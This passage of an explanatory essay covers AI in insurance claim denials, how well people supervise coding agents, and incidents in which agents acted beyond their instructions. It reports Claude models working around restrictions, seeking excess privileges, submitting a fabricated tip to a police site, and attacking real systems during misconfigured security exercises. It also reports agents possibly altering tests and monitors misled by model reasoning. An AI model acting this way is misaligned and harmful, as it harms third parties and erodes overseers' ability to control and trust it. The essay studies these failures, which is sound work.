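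Even among people who appeal, reversals are an imperfect measure of mistakes. Cigna says its doctors overturn denials when patients supply information showing that the service was necessary. In those cases, the first decision may have been reasonable based on the codes alone. And van Terheyden lost his first appeal over a test that an outside doctor later found justified.

Appeal figures are more useful when more patients appeal. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. Roughly 307,000 denials were therefore reversed, or nearly 10% of the total. About 2.8 million were never reviewed on appeal, and the figures include denials made without any AI. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal PxDx denials.

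An insurer could learn much more by having independent doctors check a random sample of the unappealed denials, as an employer can do with rejected applications. It could also test its reviewers by secretly adding to their batches some claims it knows it should pay, much as researchers have measured how accurately people approve the actions of coding agents.

### Laws that require a doctor

When ProPublica published its findings, many US states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on one such rule in California's Health and Safety Code, which they read as requiring licensed physicians, "not computers", to decide what is medically necessary. Cigna used PxDx for years while rules like this were in force. A former Cigna official said the company's lawyers had approved the idea, although some executives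 thought it might be in a legal grey area. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with the state's law. But the regulator can't tell whether doctors are doing this if it sees only a signed letter.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make that decision. The law also requires the insurer to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and bars the tool from relying only on group data. This is better than requiring only a signature, because someone can check whether the reviewer opened the patient's records. But the law doesn't set a minimum review time or require insurers to publish how often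 their doctors disagree with the software.

It is still unclear whether SB 1120 has changed what insurers do. Finding out would require comparing how long reviews took, and how many proposed denials doctors rejected, before and after January 2025. The history of PxDx suggests that a rule requiring a doctor can easily produce more signatures without more judgement. SB 1120 may also have little effect on nH Predict, since Tunheim's ruling suggests that federal law would override much of what a state tries to require of Medicare Advantage plans. Still, these laws and the insurers' own promises gave patients grounds to sue, because without them Cigna could have said that it used the list to decide claims.

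### Who pays for a mistake

Cigna's doctors decide quickly, and a Swedish radiologist may also clear a normal mammogram quickly, but she has the images in front of her and can recall the woman if a tumour is visible. The Swedish researchers also followed up the women the radiologists cleared. Neither insurer has published anything comparable about the patients it turned down.

The incentives also differ. A missed cancer harms the woman most, but the health service also has to treat her later, when treatment may be harder and more expensive. A wrongly denied claim saves money unless the patient fights it. Suppose Cigna wrongly refuses to pay for 100 tests costing $350 each, and 5% of the patients appeal and win. Cigna then pays $1,750, and the other $33,250 stays with Cigna or with the employer that funds the plan. The remaining patients pay for their own tests, or sometimes the clinics cover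 the cost, because Cigna's contracts often bar clinics from billing patients for denied claims. This can happen without anyone at Cigna intending it, but it gives the company less reason to look for its own mistakes.

Cigna could run something like the Swedish trial fairly cheaply by having doctors review the full files for 500 randomly chosen mismatched claims, then comparing the results with what PxDx would have done. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $300 each, the 500 reviews would cost $150,000, compared with the $2.4 million a year that Cigna expected to save on the nerve test alone.

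## Coding agents and the people who approve their actions

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes, edits and runs software. A programmer who approves its actions has more reason to check them than a doctor who signs Cigna's denials has to check those. A bad command could wreck the programmer's own project, while the doctor doesn't have to pay for the test if she is wrong to deny it. Many of the detailed figures on how people supervise coding agents come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and so has an interest in how the figures look.

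### From an instruction to a finished change

When a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for and read the relevant code, edit it and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. After each step, the model uses the result to choose the next one, so nobody writes the sequence in advance. The agent can run any command the programmer could type, and she can interrupt it at any time.

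In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it edits a file or runs most commands. In plan mode, it reads the code and proposes a plan, and normally doesn't edit anything until the user approves. It also saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can undo its edits. Those copies can't restore records that a command has deleted from a company's live database, so approval matters much more for that kind of command.

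Her instruction doesn't specify how to get the tests to pass. The agent could repair the program or change the tests, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that coding agents may change the tests. Either way, the agent chooses the means to her goal, though only repairing the program gives her what she wanted.

### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions. It classified each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and credited it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution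 decisions.

Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That is a fair summary of the averages, but execution decisions can matter a great deal. If a programmer asks for a login page and the agent chooses how to store the passwords, the site's customers may well care more about that choice than about anything in the plan.

The two percentages also don't give the user's overall share of decisions, which depends on how many of each kind a session has. If a session has 10 planning decisions and 50 execution decisions, a user with average shares makes 7 of the first and 10 of the second, or 28% of the total. If it has 10 of each, she makes 7 and 2, or 45%. Even a correct overall figure would count choosing a file name the same as choosing a database.

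The larger weakness is that a model classified who made each decision. Suppose the agent proposes an approach and the user types "fine". She has approved it but may not have considered alternatives, and the 70% depends on how the model classifies such cases. The model can also miss choices that nobody mentions, such as leaving out a check for invalid input. If it does, it probably undercounts the agent's decisions, because the agent writes most of the code.

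The model's judgements are difficult to check. Anthropic compared some of the model's classifications with automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. This is good evidence that the model can identify the type of work, but it does not test whether the model attributes decisions correctly. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic notes that sessions may be too long and complex for people to provide reliable answers for comparison.

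The number of actions per prompt, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript, gives the split some support. Each prompt set off about 10 actions on average. The average was about eight when the model attributed over 80% of the execution decisions to the user, and about 16 when it attributed over 80% of the planning decisions to Claude. The classification therefore seems to track a real difference, though nobody should rely on the exact 70%. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user, which make up a substantial share of use. Including them would presumably lower the share of decisions that people make.

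Users who hand over more work don't necessarily know less about the task. A prompt from someone the model rated an expert at the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often.

### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one prompt), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

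Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users now supervise by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by checking every step. This is plausible, and interruptions are better evidence of supervision than approvals alone, because interrupting takes some attention while clicking "yes" may take none.

Still, experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns. A typical session in the June study had about four turns. If interruptions were independent, an experienced user would get through about 69% of such sessions without interrupting, compared with 81% for a newcomer. Not every interruption is a correction. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

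The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Through these stops, the agent chooses which decisions to return to the user.

### What an approval is worth

Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Much of the gap is probably because plans come up occasionally and describe the work in ordinary language, whereas prompts for single commands can come dozens or hundreds of times a day.

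A low override rate like this 3% could mean that users are careless or that almost all the commands are harmless. Finding out what users catch requires knowing which commands they should have rejected.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

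The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where nothing dangerous ever ran. They had no project of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Programmers working on their own code would probably do better than 13.6%, but this experiment can't show by how much. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, which was just as artificial at the start.

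Approval gives little protection at these rates. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands and 1% of them are dangerous. Reviewers would approve about 86 of the 100 dangerous commands (86.4%) and 9,603 of the 9,900 others (97%). Dangerous commands would then make up about 0.89% of those that run, down from 1% of those proposed, and only about 14 of the roughly 311 rejections would stop something dangerous. The 1% is invented, and the two approval rates come from different groups, the 86.4% from the paid testers and the 97% from real users. But even if reviewers caught half of the dangerous commands, about 0.52% of the commands that run would still be dangerous.

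In the experiment, testers added little protection beyond the automated check, at least against the clearly dangerous commands in this test. Testers mostly missed the same commands as the check and rejected only six that it allowed. Adding their rejections to the check's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

People do much better in some other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven.

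This is far better than 13.6%, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants practised on examples first and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for unwanted actions. The testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to what a programmer faces. Reviewers seem to pay attention when unwanted actions are common. An automated check in Yan's study stopped about 54% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than the people did, so the large advantage automation had in Anthropic's test doesn't extend to every check and every kind of mistake.

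Yan also let participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. This group let through 148 unwanted actions, about 60% of the total, and participants had clicked to approve 133 of them.

### What programmers say about their own approvals

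For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

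About 77% of the programmers said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, an overall approval rate tells us little about the requests that matter most. But these answers are self-reported, while the 13.6% figure was measured using a clearly dangerous command, the sort of request programmers say they check.

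Salerno and colleagues conclude that a user's approvals may not reflect her preferences, which matters to companies that want software to learn what each user would allow. Someone who has approved the same kind of command 50 times may be content with it, or may be tired or in a hurry. If the software treats all 50 clicks as preferences, it may start approving things on her behalf that she never really considered.

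### The automated check becomes the default

Anthropic first offered its automated check as an optional research preview, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 7 August 2026 it announced that from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans would start in this "auto mode" instead of asking for approval. In October it extended the change to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on every plan. Users can switch back to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and companies can turn auto mode off.

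In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most actions before they run. It checks for actions that are destructive or irreversible, reach outside the user's systems, or go beyond what the user asked for. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

The documentation describes the second model as reviewing actions "instead of you", which is unusually frank. Cigna, by comparison, had a doctor sign each denial. By the definition used here, the second model makes a decision each time it allows or blocks an action with consequences. Anthropic and the customer set its rules, but they don't know which commands it will stop, just as the people who choose a credit-score cut-off don't know which applicants will be refused.

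In the earlier example, the automated check would let through 11 of the 100 dangerous commands, while the reviewers would let through 86. Anthropic's other comparison, of real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, is weaker. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model also graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

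These comparisons don't include how often the check blocks something harmless. That rate matters because a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. Engineers at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, got at least one denial in about 10% of their sessions, which suggests that the check isn't blocking everything. That figure doesn't show how many of the denials were justified.

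The change also has a commercial side. At business customers that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. More enthusiastic users may have switched first, so auto mode may not have caused all of the difference. But this is the pressure Gwern described, where human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as the software gets faster. In this case, the company could also argue that the approval had very little effect.

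Auto mode changes the permission prompts, and Anthropic says it also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. In February, Anthropic had described such stops as an important kind of oversight and urged other developers to train their models to ask. Fewer questions may suit a user who wants to leave the agent running for hours, but the agent then makes some of the choices she would have made. The 13.6% figure is not evidence for this part of the change, because the experiment tested permission prompts, not questions about which approach to take.

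Even with the check, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible advice, but if reviewers are as inattentive as the testers were, switching the prompts back on won't be enough to follow it.

### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a five-level scale for describing such changes, with each level named after the role that remains for the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to help sort company systems by risk. It traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised, long before AI agents, for the remote control of undersea equipment.

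| Level | User's role | If she asks for a login page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the tasks, and she can edit the plan or take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks for her preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs her to sign off on something consequential |
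| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every choice, and she can read the log or shut it off |

A user who edits the agent's plan and then works alongside it is a collaborator. Manual mode is harder to classify. The agent leads, so the user is mostly an approver, but she has to approve far more than the consequential actions that Feng and colleagues had in mind. Auto mode makes her more of an observer. She only observes in a session where the check blocks nothing, the agent asks nothing and she doesn't interrupt. Even then, auto mode isn't quite level 5, because a level 5 observer can only switch the agent off, while she can still redirect it or write rules that force it to ask.

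The scale has no role for the automated check that takes over the approver's work. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, but they define the user as whoever makes the original request, and the check doesn't make one. A company could therefore accurately describe its product as level 4 or 5 without telling a customer who, if anyone, reviews the agent's actions.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from what a system can do. Claude Code is a good example, since one keystroke changes the user's role without changing the model. They also recognise that the levels describe a design and may not match what people do. They ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and point out that if a risky action needs only a simple approval, a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 one. Many users in manual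 mode were probably closer to observers than the design suggested, so the change of default may have taken less control from them than it seems.

### The case that users still decide what matters

Losing the permission prompts may not matter much if users make the important choices elsewhere. By Anthropic's count, users make most of the planning decisions, and they send back 39% of plans. Someone who has agreed what to build, how to build it and how to test it doesn't need to approve every command that lists the files in a folder.

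Interviews with developers also suggest that a count of approval clicks captures little of their supervision. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who did most of their supervision during planning. One could let agents run "for days without interruption" if the plan was detailed enough. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of supervision: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

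Software also suits this way of working because programmers can run it, test it and compare versions before anyone else uses it. In the February study, a model classified only 0.8% of the actions taken through Anthropic's public interface for developers as irreversible. If almost every action can be undone, checking the finished work may make more sense than approving each step. Anthropic also argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It says experienced users already supervise by monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, so such a rule would add friction without necessarily making anything safer.

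These are good arguments against approval prompts for routine commands, but they support less well the claim that users decide everything important. Even by Anthropic's count, about 30% of planning decisions aren't the users', and the choice of how to store passwords may never appear in the plan. At an average rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day also takes eight that nobody can reverse.

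### The case that oversight is eroding

Users who rely on reviewing the finished work need the time and knowledge to do it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading a week's output would take 20 to 40 hours, which is half to all of a 40-hour working week.

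Developers therefore look for shortcuts. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests are often a reasonable shortcut, but they check only what somebody thought to test, and the agent may have written or changed them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so these interviews can't show how common the habit is. But all 17 used agents regularly and most had many years of experience, so less experienced users probably don't check more thoroughly.

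Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine handles, the less practice the operator gets, and the less they know about what is going on when they suddenly have to take over. This leaves them least prepared for the rare cases where the machine fails.

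Several different effects come under this heading, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The fall from 17% to 5% is direct evidence that attention fades within a session. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes another effect. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, people with a coding agent did better on a first task but understood the code less well, and they lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend it without the agent. This suggests that a programmer might also be unable to spot a flaw in code that an agent wrote for her.

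A lasting loss of skill is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on research into older kinds of automation and on people's own reports, and they describe some of the evidence as early. Measuring the effect in programmers would require testing the same people's ability to find faults before and after a year or more of using agents. More experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is slight evidence against such a loss, since users who had lost the ability to supervise would probably interrupt less.

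Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor supervision could unintentionally get worse. Companies may treat approvals as a sign that an agent is doing well and train the next version on them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which are harder to review properly. This is the same problem as sycophancy in chatbots, except that the user is approving actions. It is a prediction, not an observed result, but the 97% suggests that raw approvals would be a poor training signal.

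One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. The reply is reasonable, but some adaptation is clearly happening, since users have moved their effort from commands to plans. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but a tired user may not read them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

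Their remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. These all take time, which customers buy agents to save. A quicker remedy is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewer finds them. Anthropic did this with commands in its experiment, and a company could do the same with plans by adding a step that would, say, leave passwords unprotected. This would test the best argument that users are still in charge, which is that they reject 39% of plans. That rate doesn't show whether they reject the bad ones.

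## Agents that took actions nobody asked for

When an upload to an internal drive at Anthropic failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic reports that its automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Another time, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude sought a role with full administrative control.

The failed upload is like the courier's shut office. The user wanted the report on the internal drive, and when the upload failed, Claude picked the next way to share it, a public site. It could have kept the report private by reporting the failure, trying the drive again or leaving the file where it was. The user probably never thought to rule out a public site, because someone asking for an upload to an internal drive has no reason to think of one.

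### Workarounds on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check the claim about impact.

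Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", which means that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When a site charges a fee or requires a token, its owner has usually chosen who gets the data. An agent that bypasses the restriction overrides that choice, and the owner, unlike the user, never gave the agent a task.

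The best-known case doesn't fit the description very well, because no restriction seems to have blocked the model. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and sent the form, leaving the name and contact fields empty. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

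The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. In a statement, the department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to the police. It also complained that Anthropic took months to inform it (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*).

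Much of the blame lies with the task, since software told to visit random pages and invent something to do there will eventually reach a form that nobody should submit. But the task didn't require the model to make up a sighting. The model could have looked up the date of a case instead, or filled in the form without sending it. It selected an action that could have wasted a detective's time, so by the definition used here it made a decision, whether or not it understood what a murder inquiry is.

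### Four tests that reached real systems

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents. All happened in security exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

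| Model | What it did outside the exercise | What it made of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | Called them a simulation almost throughout |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
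| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Took the internet for a complete replica, then realised that it was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort the task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in the same depth |

Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to get past obstacles. It couldn't get the account it needed to publish the package, so it tried several ways to register and at one point looked for money to pay for what it lacked. Nobody had asked for these steps, but it was working on the exercise the whole time. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no cooperation with other agents in any of the four incidents.

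### The case for calling it a fault

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the setup: "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." Several facts support this. The instructions were false, the connection was misconfigured, and none of the prompts listed which systems were off limits. The models had orders to hack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic includes in its products. If the internet had been simulated, publishing a package might even have been the intended solution. The early Opus 4.6 apparently tried to stop and couldn't.

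Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned, which seems right. In July it had gone further, calling the incidents closer to operational failures and saying that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it was based on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

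The Opus 4.7 run is the clearest case of a badly specified task. The model identified the company as real but wrongly treated the attack as authorised. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so one sentence in the original instructions might have prevented most of the damage.

### The case for calling it a decision

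Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it had plenty of evidence that the instructions were wrong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, a conclusion the model clearly drew only about 1% of the time during the run.

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It therefore seems that the model could recognise the risk when it chose the plan, but discounted it more as the work went on.

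In the replays, Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without them. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet made a large difference to what the model did. With that line, it never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

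A defender of the fault reading can reply that this is just a deeper fault, and one of Anthropic's results fits that reply. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. That looks more like a defect than a considered choice, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. But "biased reasoning", Anthropic's name for the problem, describes a defect in how the model selects among options. The model is still the one selecting, just as a judge who ignores half of the evidence still decides the case.

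The reminder result also matters to anyone who relies on written limits, because an instruction given at the start of a ten-hour task may have little effect by the end. A reminder might do better than 40% in ordinary work, because Anthropic started these replays near harmful actions, when the model was already well on its way to taking them.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access switched on deliberately, not through misconfiguration. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the other 34 it didn't, so staying within scope was evidently possible. The design is still open to criticism, and the institute no longer switches on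 internet access as standard.

The two readings are compatible because they explain different things. Real systems were within reach because the connection was open, but what happened to them depended on the model's choices. The open connection explains most of what happened with Opus 4.7, because better instructions would have changed a lot, but it leaves out too much of what happened with Mythos 5.

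Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably true of attacks, but the failed upload happened during everyday work inside the company and followed the same pattern on a small scale.

### Who answers for the agent's choice

Whether the model malfunctioned or made a decision, it isn't responsible, because it can't pay damages or apologise to the police in any way that would count. The Philadelphia police addressed their demand to technology companies, and Prokerala reports that the White House responded to the incidents by directing AI firms to secure their systems. Both demands make sense in either case.

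The readings may still affect how companies divide the blame. Whoever set up the test, possibly the outside partner, would be responsible for misconfiguring it, while Anthropic would be responsible for training a model that pressed on despite the evidence. The two problems also need different fixes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor addresses both problems because it blocks the action whatever the model chooses. Changing what the model would choose requires different training, which Anthropic is also working on.

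Publication makes it harder for anyone who now gives Mythos 5 an open connection and no safeguards to claim that they could not have foreseen the result.

### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

Users cannot review a choice that an agent does not mention. Suppose a manager asks an agent for last year's total sales, and the March file is missing. The other 11 monthly files add up to £1.1 million. The agent fills the gap with their average, £100,000, and reports a total of £1.2 million. March sales were really £40,000, so the total is £60,000 too high, but nothing in the answer shows the manager that part of it is an estimate. If the agent had added "the March file was missing, so I estimated it", she could have asked a colleague for the file.

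The manager's company could instruct the agent to mention every obstacle it meets. It should also test whether the agent still follows that instruction late in a long task, because a reminder quickly lost its effect on Mythos 5.

An agent's choices can go unnoticed even when it hides nothing. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four September incidents, and the transcripts recorded everything. But Anthropic didn't discover the January incident with Opus 4.6 until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The Mythos 5 run alone contains nearly 1,900 actions. A log that long is useful to investigators, but it doesn't help a user notice a problem the same day.

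The agent's own account can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. The automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A useful report should therefore state which step failed, what the agent did instead, and which outside systems it touched, separately from the agent's interpretation of those facts. The statement "I published a package on a public site" would have alerted somebody even if the agent had added that the site wasn't real.

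Customers can test for this with little effort by creating an obstacle, such as removing a file or revoking a permission, and comparing what the agent did with what it reported. Anthropic has since built harder versions for its own models, including an exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

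## Buying through an AI agent

An AI agent makes choices for its user even when it runs into no obstacles. Suppose someone asks a shopping agent for "a good mouse pad under $20" and goes off to do something else. She has chosen the kind of product and the most she will pay. The agent chooses a shop and search terms, and may open several of the listings or none. It finds a $9 pad with 4.3 stars and an $18 pad with 4.6, and has to decide whether the extra 0.3 of a star is worth another $9. At some point it stops looking and buys a pad.

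The buyer made none of these later choices. They are small, but they are decisions as defined here, because they determine which pad arrives and which seller gets the money. The company behind the agent may also have limited which products it could choose from. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy warns that an agent supplied by a platform may never show a competitor's product, even one that would suit the buyer better, and that most users won't realise this.

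### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested how agents make the final choice between products. They built a mock online shop called ACES with eight categories of goods, including mouse pads, toothpaste and washing machines. Each category has eight real listings copied from Amazon, shown in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to buy something that would work well for a typical person, then adds one product to the basket. It can't open product pages, so the test doesn't measure how agents search.

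For the main experiment, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page in each category. In each version, they shuffled the products' positions, randomly altered their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and put the tags "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" on random listings. In a real shop the top product may sell well because it is good, so placing products at random helps separate the effect of position from that of quality.

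The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues described each model's choices with a formula in which every product gets a score:

P(product) = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all eight products)

For GPT-4.1, price and rating contribute −1.612 × ln(price) + 8.300 × rating to the score. Suppose the two mouse pads are otherwise identical. The $18 pad costs twice as much, which lowers its score by 1.612 × ln 2, or 1.12, but its extra 0.3 of a star adds 2.49. Its score is therefore 1.37 higher, so GPT-4.1 is e^1.37, or about 3.9, times as likely to put it in the basket as the $9 pad.

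GPT-4.1 therefore buys the more expensive of these two pads about 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 59% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores are averages over all eight categories, so the percentages for real mouse pads would be somewhat different. None of the three models is misreading the request. The word "good" leaves open how much an extra star is worth, so each model decides that itself, and the buyer pays $9 or $18 depending on its choice.

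### The value of the top row

A product's position is harder to defend as a reason for buying it. If all eight products were identical, an agent that ignored position would choose the product in each spot 12.5% of the time, but the fitted scores give quite different figures.

| Position of the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, far left | 11% | 37% | 13% |
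| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, far right | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, far right | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| Whole top row | 77% | 74% | 59% |

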